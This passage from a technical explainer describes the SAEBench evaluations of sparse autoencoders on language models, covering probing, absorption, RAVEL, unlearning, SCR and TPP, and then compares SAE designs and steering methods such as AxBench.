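Suppose latent A averages 2.0 on French texts and 0.1 on other texts, while latent B averages 5.0 and 4.8. Their relevance is the difference between the two averages, 1.9 for A and 0.2 for B, so with k = 1 the probe uses latent A, even though latent B fires more strongly. If the probe labels 450 of 500 French texts and 50 of 500 other texts as French, its accuracy is 0.90.

The ranking can pick a poor latent because it compares only averages. A latent that averages 40 on a tenth of the French texts and 0 on everything else has a relevance of 4, so it would displace latent A. But a probe that uses it misses nine-tenths of the French texts and scores 0.55. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE has a good latent that wasn't selected. Karvonen and colleagues kept the rule because it is simple and because an earlier study of neurons found that it performed about as well as more complex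 ones.

The 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets: Bias in Bios (biographies labelled by profession), Amazon reviews (by product category and by sentiment), Europarl (by language), GitHub code (by programming language) and AG News (by topic). Each task is to separate one class from the others in a group of up to five classes. The researchers test k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because one latent per concept is easiest for a person to use. The larger values allow for concepts that the model spreads over several latents.

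A high score at k = 1 means that a single latent tracks the label on this kind of text, but the latent may represent something else that is correlated with the label. For example, if most of the nurses in a sample are women, a latent for female pronouns will score above chance at detecting nurses.

The sparse probing score also does not measure the quality of the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that its latents fired as before but wrote the wrong directions back into the model. The score at k = 5 only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, although the shuffled SAE could no longer reconstruct activations or be used to change the model predictably. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.744, so a score in the 0.70s at k = 5 is weak evidence that training achieved anything.

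### The sae-probes version

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to compare probes on SAE latents with probes that don't use an SAE. SAEBench later added sae-probes, a test based on this collection. The software's page on the Python Package Index, *SAE Bench*, lists sae-probes next to the original sparse probing test, which brings the suite of "8 evaluations" to nine.

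The tasks are more varied, and some are deliberately hard. They include deciding whether a headline ran on a front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The original test has 35 tasks built from five datasets, so Chanin is counting datasets when he contrasts the 113 tasks with five in the original.

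The prompts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the probe uses the latents at the last token only, whereas the original test averages them over the whole text. One task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent that fires only on those words would do well after averaging but would usually be inactive at the last token. To do well there, a latent has to respond to information that the model has carried forward to the end of the sentence.

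The ranking of latents stays the same, but the logistic regression has an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten settings for each probe and choose among them by cross-validation, fitting the probe on part of the training data and checking it on the rest. A single setting might not suit every task. They report the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for classifying an example as positive. The current version also reports accuracy and F1.

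PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark* documents sae-probes, a package that runs the test on any SAE that the SAELens library can load. Its sample run uses k = 1 and k = 16, and it has optional settings for scarce or unbalanced training data. Its scores are not interchangeable with those from the original test. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.871 at k = 5 in the original test and 0.806 in sae-probes. The newer version still doesn't use the decoder, and shuffling the decoder left its score unchanged at 0.881 in a smaller set of runs.

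### The absorption score

Feature absorption leaves gaps in a general latent where more specific latents have taken over. To measure it, researchers need a concept whose correct answer they know for every input, and the first letter of a word is one. The steps are:

1. Take every token in the model's vocabulary that consists of English letters, with or without a leading space. Use 80% for training and 20% for testing.
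2. For each letter, train a probe on the model's own activations. The probe's direction p, with length 1, stands in for the true "starts with S" feature.
3. Find the latent that best identifies the letter by itself. This is the main latent. Add another latent to the main group whenever doing so raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, up to a limit of ten.
4. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, calculate how much each latent contributes along p, and compare the main latents with the rest.

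Because step 3 can put several latents in the main group, the test does not penalise feature splitting. The score for a token is then:

```
contribution of latent i = hᵢ × (dᵢ · p)
M = total contribution of the main latents
A = total contribution of the absorbing latents
absorption = A / (A + M)
```

Here dᵢ is latent i's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The absorbing latents are all those that have a positive contribution and are outside the main group. If the main latents supply as much of p as the activation contains, the token's absorption is 0. SAEBench averages absorption over the tokens that the probe classified correctly, then reports 1 minus the average so that higher is better.

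For example, the activation for the token "short" might have a component of 2.2 along p. If the main latent fires at 2 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with p, then M = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If a latent for "short" fires at 4 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with p, then A = 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The absorption is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.6) = 0.2. If the main latent had not fired, the absorption would be 1.

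The rule for what counts as absorption has changed. In the December 2024 version, Karvonen and colleagues looked only at tokens that the main latents failed to identify. A latent counted as absorbing if its cosine similarity with p was at least 0.025 and it supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection onto p. The latent for "short" supplies 18%, so it would not have counted. Karvonen and colleagues dropped these limits in the 2025 paper after finding that absorption is often partial or shared among several latents. The new rule includes such cases, but it also counts accidental overlap. For example, forty unrelated latents that each contribute 0.01 add up to 0.4, the same amount as the latent for "short" contributes.

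The 2024 study that named absorption used a stricter test, which counted a latent as absorbing only if setting it to zero harmed the model's spelling. This test works only in early and middle layers, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer. SAEBench's version works at every layer but shows only that a latent contains the letter's direction, not that the model uses it.

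If an SAE shows little absorption on this test, its main latents carry most of what its dictionary represents about first letters. It could get that result by having few working latents. In the December 2024 results, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs, but they had the most after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training. The researchers think the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which can't absorb anything. An SAE can also score well by losing information, because A + M covers only what the latents represent. If the main latent contributes 0.1 of the 2.2 and no other latent contributes anything, the SAE has discarded 95% of the letter's signal but still gets a perfect absorption score of 0.

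### RAVEL

The tests described so far show which latents accompany a concept. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether latents can control one fact without disturbing others. For example, changing the latents should make the model complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

To try this, researchers run the SAE on the token "Paris" and on the token "Tokyo". They copy the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decode the result, put it back into the residual stream and let the model finish the sentence. If a name has several tokens, they change only the last one. The selection is a mask m with one entry per latent, 1 for latents to copy and 0 for the rest:

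```
new value of latent i = mᵢ × (value for Tokyo) + (1 − mᵢ) × (value for Paris)
```

Nobody knows in advance which latents carry a city's country, so Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples. Half of them reward changing the chosen attribute, and half reward leaving other attributes alone. The entries can take values between 0 and 1 at first, and training gradually forces them towards one end or the other. A separate set of 3,000 examples then gives two scores. The cause score measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final disentanglement score is their average. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, which gives 0.706. (The written description in that paper swaps the names "isolation" and "disentangle", but its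 figures fit the definition used here.)

The data cover the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. Because the test makes sense only for facts the model knows, the researchers keep the 500 names and 90 sentence templates on which the model is most accurate. SAEBench includes these data only for Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin could not run the test on SAEs for GPT-2 or Llama.

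As a ceiling for the score, Karvonen and colleagues trained a method that can learn its own directions in the activations instead of relying on an SAE's latents, and it reached 0.87. The floor is well above zero for an SAE that reconstructs perfectly. A mask that copies nothing changes no attributes, so it scores 1 for isolation and 0 for cause, an average of 0.5. A mask that copies everything replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's and also averages near 0.5. The two component scores are therefore more informative than the average.

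Real SAEs can score below 0.5 on RAVEL because poor reconstruction lowers the score. In SCR and TPP, researchers change the latents and then add back the original reconstruction error x − x̂, so that the only change comes from those latents. In RAVEL, researchers leave the error out because adding it back often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. The SAE with the shuffled decoder scored 0.29.

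A high score would show that some set of latents encodes a city's country separately from its language, but not that the set is small or that a person could interpret it. The score does not limit the number of latents in the mask, so an SAE that spreads country information over 200 obscure latents can score as well as one with a clear latent for each country, provided that training finds all 200.

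### Unlearning

The unlearning test measures whether an SAE's latents are precise enough for a developer to remove hazardous knowledge from a model without making it worse at anything else. Karvonen and colleagues adapted it from 2024 work by Farrell and colleagues. The test uses WMDP-bio, a collection of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology together with related text.

1. Measure how often each latent fires on 1,024 passages of the biology text and on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia.
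2. Discard latents whose firing rate on Wikipedia is above a limit, either 0.001 or 0.01.
3. From the rest, keep the 10 or 20 latents that fire most often on the biology text.
4. Whenever one of these latents fires, replace its activation with −25, −50, −100 or −200.
5. Test the altered model on WMDP-bio and on four unrelated subjects from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam: US history, geography, computer science and human aging.

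Step 4 does more than remove the latent's contribution. If the latent was firing at 8 and its decoder direction has length 1, setting the latent to −50 moves the activation 58 units opposite to that direction.

The options in steps 2 to 4 make 16 combinations. The researchers set aside any combination that brings accuracy on the MMLU questions to 0.99 or lower, then record the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among those left. Suppose three combinations give these results:

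| MMLU accuracy | WMDP-bio accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.90 | Allowed |
| 0.993 | 0.72 | Allowed, and the lowest |
| 0.950 | 0.40 | Excluded |

The recorded accuracy is 0.72, and a lower accuracy means a better unlearning score. The third combination removes far more biology knowledge but does too much damage elsewhere.

The test needs a capable model because researchers can't remove knowledge the model doesn't have. To exclude lucky guesses, both accuracies count only the questions that the unaltered model answers correctly in every possible order of the options. Few questions pass this filter for a weak model, so its result depends on a small sample. Gemma-2-2B was good enough on only one of the existing unlearning datasets, which is why the test covers only biology. Chanin adds that the test requires a chat model, whereas SAEBench's other tests use base models. If the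 SAE comes from the base model, a poor result may partly reflect a mismatch between the base and chat models.

At best, success shows that a few latents respond to hazardous biology and have little effect on other subjects. But an SAE could also succeed with latents that respond to any biology. Setting such a latent to a large negative value would disrupt the model whenever biology came up, even in harmless questions. The test would not detect that damage, because none of the four comparison subjects is biology. A wrong answer also does not prove that the knowledge has been removed from the model's weights, since the intervention changes only its activations.

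### Spurious correlation removal

An SAE can succeed on RAVEL and unlearning even when the selected latents hold only part of a concept, because a large enough change to a few of them may change the model's answer. Setting latents to zero is a harder test, because it removes the concept and leaves others intact only if the selected latents hold all of that concept and nothing else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) built SCR and TPP on this idea in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*.

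SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and switches off those that should be irrelevant. To build a biased classifier, the researchers first train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these texts, so the probe learns to use both gender and profession. They then test it on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses, where relying on gender causes mistakes.

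To correct the classifier, they train another probe to detect gender and give every latent an attribution score for it:

```
attribution of latent i = (dᵢ · P) × (mean of hᵢ on positive texts − mean of hᵢ on negative texts)
```

P is the gender probe's weight vector. A latent has a large attribution if its decoder direction, dᵢ, affects the probe's output and its average activation differs between the sexes. For example, a latent with dᵢ · P = 0.5 that averages 3 on biographies of women and 1 on those of men has an attribution of 1. One with dᵢ · P = 0.9 that averages 4 on both has an attribution of 0. The researchers set the latents with the largest absolute attributions to zero and measure the biased classifier's accuracy again, without retraining it.

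```
SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)
```

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on the balanced set. A_base is the accuracy of the biased classifier, A_abl is the accuracy of the same classifier with the latents set to zero, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict profession from unbiased data. If they are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, then SCR = 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43, so the intervention closed about 43% of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle probe. The score is negative if the intervention makes the classifier less accurate.

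The data consist of four pairs of professions, including surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, including software and electronics. For the Amazon reviews, sentiment replaces gender.

The SCR score depends on how many latents the researchers set to zero. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin measured 0.17 with 10 latents zeroed, 0.26 with 20 and 0.35 with 50. The SAEBench paper concentrates on 20 because a person could inspect that many, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard. No one knows the correct number of latents for a concept, as the 2024 paper acknowledges, so two SCR scores are comparable only if the same number of latents was zeroed for both.

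A high SCR score indicates that a small group of latents contains much of the gender signal and little of what the classifier needs to recognise professions. These latents may also respond to unrelated concepts. A latent that responds to both women and football would work as well as one that responds only to women, because football is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor or a nurse.

The original version partly guarded against such latents by using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge. It rated each latent's connection to each concept from 0 to 4, based on five texts on which the latent fired and the five tokens that the latent promoted most. The researchers tuned the judge's instructions on 60 examples they had labelled themselves. Agreement with their labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was moderate at best, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for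 profession. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. SAEBench leaves the judge out to save money and avoid its biases, so the current SCR score includes no check on whether a person could understand the latents.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Researchers can apply TPP to many more datasets than SCR because TPP needs only texts that fall into several classes, while SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

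For each class, the researchers train a probe that separates it from a mixture of the others. They find the latents with the highest attribution for that class, set them to zero and measure the accuracy of all five probes. SCR ignores the sign of the attribution, but TPP keeps only latents that push towards the class. With a good SAE, setting the dentist latents to zero should greatly reduce the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the accountant probe's.

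The SAEBench paper prints the score as follows, where A_j is the accuracy of the probe for class j and A_ij is its accuracy after the latents for class i go to zero:

```
TPP as printed = mean over i = j of (A_ij − A_j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_ij − A_j)
```

This gives a good SAE a negative score, although the paper treats high scores as good. Suppose the intended probe falls from 0.95 to 0.67 and the others fall from 0.95 to 0.90. The result is −0.28 − (−0.05) = −0.23, and greater damage to the intended probe would lower it further.

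Output from the SAEBench code settles the matter. A results file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, covers a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 20 latents at zero, it lists an intended difference of 0.28, an unintended difference of 0.17 and a total of 0.11. The code therefore subtracts in the opposite order and records losses of accuracy as positive numbers:

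```
TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_ij) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij)
```

Under this convention, the example above scores 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23, and higher is better. Chanin also describes the score as the drop for the intended probe minus the drop for the others.

The same file shows how much the total can hide.

| Dataset | Latents set to zero | Loss for intended probe | Loss for other probes | TPP |
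|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Biographies | 20 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Biographies | 500 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Amazon reviews | 20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | 500 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

With 20 latents, both datasets score 0.11, but for opposite reasons. In the biographies, the intervention badly damages every probe, which suggests that the selected latents encode something common to all the professions. In the reviews, it has a small effect on the intended probe and almost none on the others, so the latents are specific but incomplete. Using more latents lowers the score on the biographies and raises it on the reviews. Reporting the two losses separately for each dataset is therefore much more useful than reporting the combined number.

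A high TPP score would mean that each class has its own latents and that the selected latents hold most of the information about that class. But as with SCR, a latent can mix the intended class with any concept outside the test without lowering the score. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights had higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model, so a high score doesn't require a trained language model. They warn against reading much into this result, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP is meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

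## What SAEBench found across seven designs

Published SAEs differ in training text, training length and much else, so a difference in their scores may have nothing to do with their design. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained a set of SAEs under matched conditions and ran their eight evaluations on them. The Matryoshka design stood out because it did better on most of the tests that use labelled concepts, though it reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best designs.

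### How the comparison worked

The group trained 252 SAEs on the residual stream, half at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and half at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. For each model, they trained all seven designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of text in the same order.

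Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty still often missed their L0 target, so the actual values run from about 20 to 1,000 or more. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports an L0 of 1,272 for one of the ReLU SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues also held training tokens, not computation, constant across widths, and a wide SAE may need more tokens to reach its best. For TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents, many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and rose slowly after that, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that longer training may still help, especially for wider SAEs.

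The most informative comparison is between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs also use the BatchTopK rule to choose which latents are active, so they differ from the BatchTopK SAEs mainly in their nested prefixes.

Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differed most.

### Reconstruction

At an L0 below 100, the designs ranked clearly on loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the gaps closed, and only P-annealing and ReLU still trailed.

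Yin and colleagues re-measured some of these SAEs, and their results show roughly how large ReLU's deficit is. The figures below are for Pythia-160M SAEs with about 4,000 latents.

| Design | L0 | Squared error | Rise in the model's loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 0.0260 | 0.404 | 94.5% |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.0134 | 0.116 | 98.4% |
| TopK | 160 | 0.0130 | 0.125 | 98.3% |

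The ReLU SAE had fewer active latents, which accounts for some of the gap, but its activation function also matters a great deal. Yin and colleagues replaced ReLU with a flexible, learnable function and continued training at the same L0. The squared error fell from 0.0260 to 0.0169. The same extra training with ReLU reduced it only to 0.0254. The learned function rises steeply just above zero, which offsets the shrinkage from the L1 penalty.

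### Where Matryoshka leads

Karvonen and colleagues report that, for L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their online summary, however, calls it "near best" on sparse probing. Its lead was clearest on absorption and SCR, where they report a margin of 30–40% over the other designs. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the others, and at smaller widths its lead shrank or disappeared.

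*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK at an L0 of 40. Matryoshka explained slightly less of the variance (70%, against 72% for BatchTopK), but its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka also needed only one latent on average to identify a first letter, while BatchTopK needed three.

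The nested prefixes seem to cause the better absorption and SCR results, because both got worse when Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the full set of latents and less to the early prefixes. That change also improved the model's loss to about BatchTopK's level. Cutting the number of prefixes from five to three had a similar result. Using ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further but considerably worsened loss recovered and automated interpretability. The standard version with five prefixes takes about 50% longer to train than an ordinary SAE.

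The five wins out of eight are weaker evidence for Matryoshka than they seem, because SCR and TPP are not independent. They use the same two sources of text and choose latents in much the same way. Chanin later concluded from an audit of the benchmark that neither should be used to evaluate SAEs. Stronger evidence for Matryoshka comes from absorption and RAVEL, and from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found the same combination of weaker reconstruction and better latents in artificial data with known features. Developers have since used the idea in Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

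### The other six designs

ReLU SAEs performed worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. They were competitive on unlearning, and those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent. That last result matters little, because few people use SAEs that dense and all the designs scored within a narrow band on sparse probing.

TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-annealing SAEs were designed mostly to improve reconstruction, and they were hard to tell apart on other metrics. A better reconstruction score did not predict better results on those metrics. For example, Gated SAEs beat P-annealing on loss recovered but consistently did worse on absorption.

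Interpretability scores rank the designs differently again. On the SAEBench test, Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka about level with BatchTopK and ahead of many other designs. Zhang and Wang applied their stricter ranking test, DAME, to a larger collection of SAEs. Averaged over their four dominance groups, P-annealing scored highest at 69.5%, followed by BatchTopK (65.9%), Matryoshka (64.6%), TopK (63.1%), ReLU (61.3%), Gated (59.5%) and JumpReLU (57.9%). These averages do not hold L0 constant, and Zhang and Wang note that their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had a high L0, so the bottom two places may not reflect the designs themselves. P-annealing ranked first here even though it came second to last on reconstruction at low L0.

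### Wider SAEs

As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR with a fixed number of zeroed latents fell for most designs and generally rose for Matryoshka. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and interpretability scores would therefore choose the widest SAE available, which often isolates concepts less well.

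Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because it would leave no small group of latents holding all of a broad concept. The early prefixes in a Matryoshka SAE would prevent this by keeping broad concepts whole.

A simpler explanation for the SCR result may be that the test interferes less with the wider SAE, since zeroing 20 latents changes 0.5% of an SAE with 4,000 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,000. The group had leaned towards this view in December 2024, when smaller TopK SAEs did better with 10 latents zeroed but had no clear advantage with up to 500.

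SAEBench compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents while zeroing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents. Zeroing a fixed number of latents removes a smaller share of a wider SAE. If that were the only reason wider SAEs did worse, zeroing more latents should have closed the gap. The paper reports that designs without nested prefixes still did worse at the larger width.

This is evidence against the simpler explanation, but it doesn't establish the feature-splitting account. One SAEBench graph shows SCR improving with width for ReLU as well as for Matryoshka, even though ReLU has no nested prefixes. ReLU had the most room to improve because it started from the lowest scores, but the feature-splitting account does not predict this exception. The ranking of designs is stable from 5 to 50 zeroed latents but not at 500, so the largest setting is also a poor guide.

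Splitting alone should also matter less as more latents are zeroed. If a wide SAE divides gender among four latents, zeroing all four removes it. A gap that persists fits better with absorption, where a latent for "nurse" might also carry part of the "female" direction. Zeroing that latent would remove some of the gender signal but also damage the profession signal the classifier needs. Karvonen and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

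### No single best L0

The best level of sparsity depends on the test.

| Test | Leading design, L0 40–200 | L0 that tends to score best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, mainly below 100 | High |
| Automated interpretability | No clear leader | Low |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka, narrowly | Middle |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | High |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Above 400 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Middle |
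| TPP | Matryoshka | Above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They had not expected such dense SAEs to score better than sparser ones on RAVEL and TPP, and they suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to separate. But denser SAEs don't score better on SCR, which is closely related to TPP, so this can't be the full explanation.

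Matryoshka leads on RAVEL and TPP at the sparsity people normally use, but the highest scores on both tests tend to come from denser SAEs, where Matryoshka often has no advantage.

### Gemma Scope and the effect of layer

The group also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, at three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These are all JumpReLU SAEs, so they can't help rank the designs. They were also trained on different text and many more tokens than the matched set, and Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets' scores directly.

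Gemma Scope's SAEs are useful for checking the width trends, which held at widths of up to a million latents and in the larger model. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Because these SAEs were trained on billions of tokens, this makes it less likely that the pattern in the matched set came from stopping the wide SAEs' training too early.

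Scores also varied a lot between layers. Unlearning scores were highest at the earlier layers and close to zero at the last layer tested in each model (19 and 31), whatever the width. Sparse probing scores rose at later layers. The effect of width can also depend on the layer. In the December 2024 results, wider SAEs were always worse at sparse probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but results were mixed in later ones. The ranking of the seven designs comes from a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, so it may not hold at other layers.

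As an example of typical values, Chanin measured 0.839 on automated interpretability and 0.722 on one-latent sparse probing for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12. In the group's own run, probing a single component of the raw activation at that layer gave 0.65.

### Why the smaller model gave different results

Reconstruction followed the same trends in Pythia-160M as in Gemma-2-2B, but SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption did not. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR was absent in Pythia-160M.

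Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model. Their labelled tests assume that the model represents spelling, professions and demographic traits well, and a small model may not. An SAE can't find separate latents for gender and profession if the model doesn't represent them separately. In that case a low score reflects the model, and a good SAE design will score no better than a bad one.

This explanation is plausible, but "the model lacks the concept" is too strong. Yin and colleagues trained probes on all the latents of a Pythia-160M SAE and reached 93.7% accuracy on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks, so the information is there. But a probe with thousands of inputs can add up many small clues, such as "court" and "client" for an attorney, even if the model has no single direction for attorneys. If the explanation is right, Pythia-160M has the clues but lacks clean directions for the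 concepts, though no one has tested this.

The SAEs themselves are another possible cause. Yin and colleagues found that only 26% of the latents in a 16,000-latent JumpReLU SAE for Pythia-160M ever fired on the test text, compared with 96% in one for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with so few active latents is effectively much narrower than its nominal width, and Matryoshka's lead depends on width. Yin and colleagues did not measure Matryoshka SAEs, so this explanation is also a guess.

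A third result complicates both accounts. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka on a small model trained only on chess games, using facts about the board as labels. Tracking the board should help such a model predict moves, yet Matryoshka was no better than the other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Perhaps facts about individual squares rarely form the kind of hierarchy in which absorption occurs. They did examine a hierarchy in a small model trained on children's stories. There, an ordinary SAE broke up its general latent for female words by giving "Lily" and "Sue" their own latents, while Matryoshka kept the general latent.

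A researcher who tests a new design on a small model could miss a real improvement. The ranking of the designs might also change again in models much larger than Gemma-2-2B.

### What it costs to run

All eight evaluations take about 110 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, plus 152 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse. The SAEBench paper's text gives 65 minutes for the evaluations and 107 for setup, but those totals come from an earlier version whose timing table left out RAVEL.

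Testing one design at six levels of sparsity therefore takes about 13.5 hours, or a little over 8 without RAVEL. Training can be cheap by comparison. In the comments on the December 2024 announcement by Karvonen and colleagues, Karvonen said that training six SAEs of this width on 200 million tokens costs about $1.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight results into one score, because the tests differ in scale and noise and because people want different things from an SAE. Someone who needs accurate reconstruction should weight the results differently from someone who needs readable latents.

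The results at an L0 of 40 show how much the scale of the scores can affect an overall comparison. With absorption reversed so that higher is better, Matryoshka scores 0.70 for variance explained and 0.95 for absorption, while BatchTopK scores 0.72 and 0.51. Matryoshka's plain average is much higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.62, but averaging their ranks gives a tie because each design wins on one measure. The plain average favours Matryoshka because absorption scores are more spread out, but that spread doesn't show that absorption matters more to the user.

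### Advice for testing a new design

Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves over L0 from 20 to 200, testing more than one layer, and varying width and training length to check that a result does not depend on one setting.

Karvonen considered the $1 run large enough to validate ideas such as Matryoshka, but in the group's later comparison, differences between designs were clearest at 65,000 latents and sometimes absent at smaller widths. A cheap run can therefore show that a design is promising, but finding no difference at 16,000 latents is a weak reason to abandon it.

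## Comparisons with probes, prompting and single neurons

A ranking of SAE designs doesn't show whether a researcher should use an SAE at all. A researcher can instead train a probe on the raw activations to detect a concept, or prompt a model to write about baseball. In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with alternatives like these, and the SAEs usually did worse. Later work has narrowed the gap in steering, mostly by choosing latents more carefully.

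### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on concept detection (deciding whether a text contains a concept) and steering (changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept). They used Gemma Scope SAEs with the instruct versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, they sampled 500 latents and used their machine-written descriptions from the website Neuronpedia as the concepts to detect or steer towards.

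The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction can detect the concept or be added to the activations to steer the model. ReFT-r1, a method the group introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

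To score steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
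| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The two SAE rows show that poor descriptions caused most of the SAEs' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the latent that best separated the labelled examples, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accept that their results partly reflect the limits of automated descriptions.

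The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a trained method could score higher by learning to tell the two models' writing apart, which an SAE latent with a fixed description could not do.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was among the best detectors but scored even lower on steering. Evidently, a direction that tracks a concept in the input does not always make the model produce that concept.

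### Choosing latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, built on the difference between latents that fire on a concept and latents that make the model write about it when amplified. One latent in a Gemma-2 model fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Another did not fire on words about hair, yet amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The first kind was common in early layers and the second in late ones, and few latents did well at both firing on a concept and steering the model toward it.

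The group computed an output score to find latents that steer the model. They listed the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, amplified the latent on a neutral prompt such as "In my experience,", and measured how likely those tokens became. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

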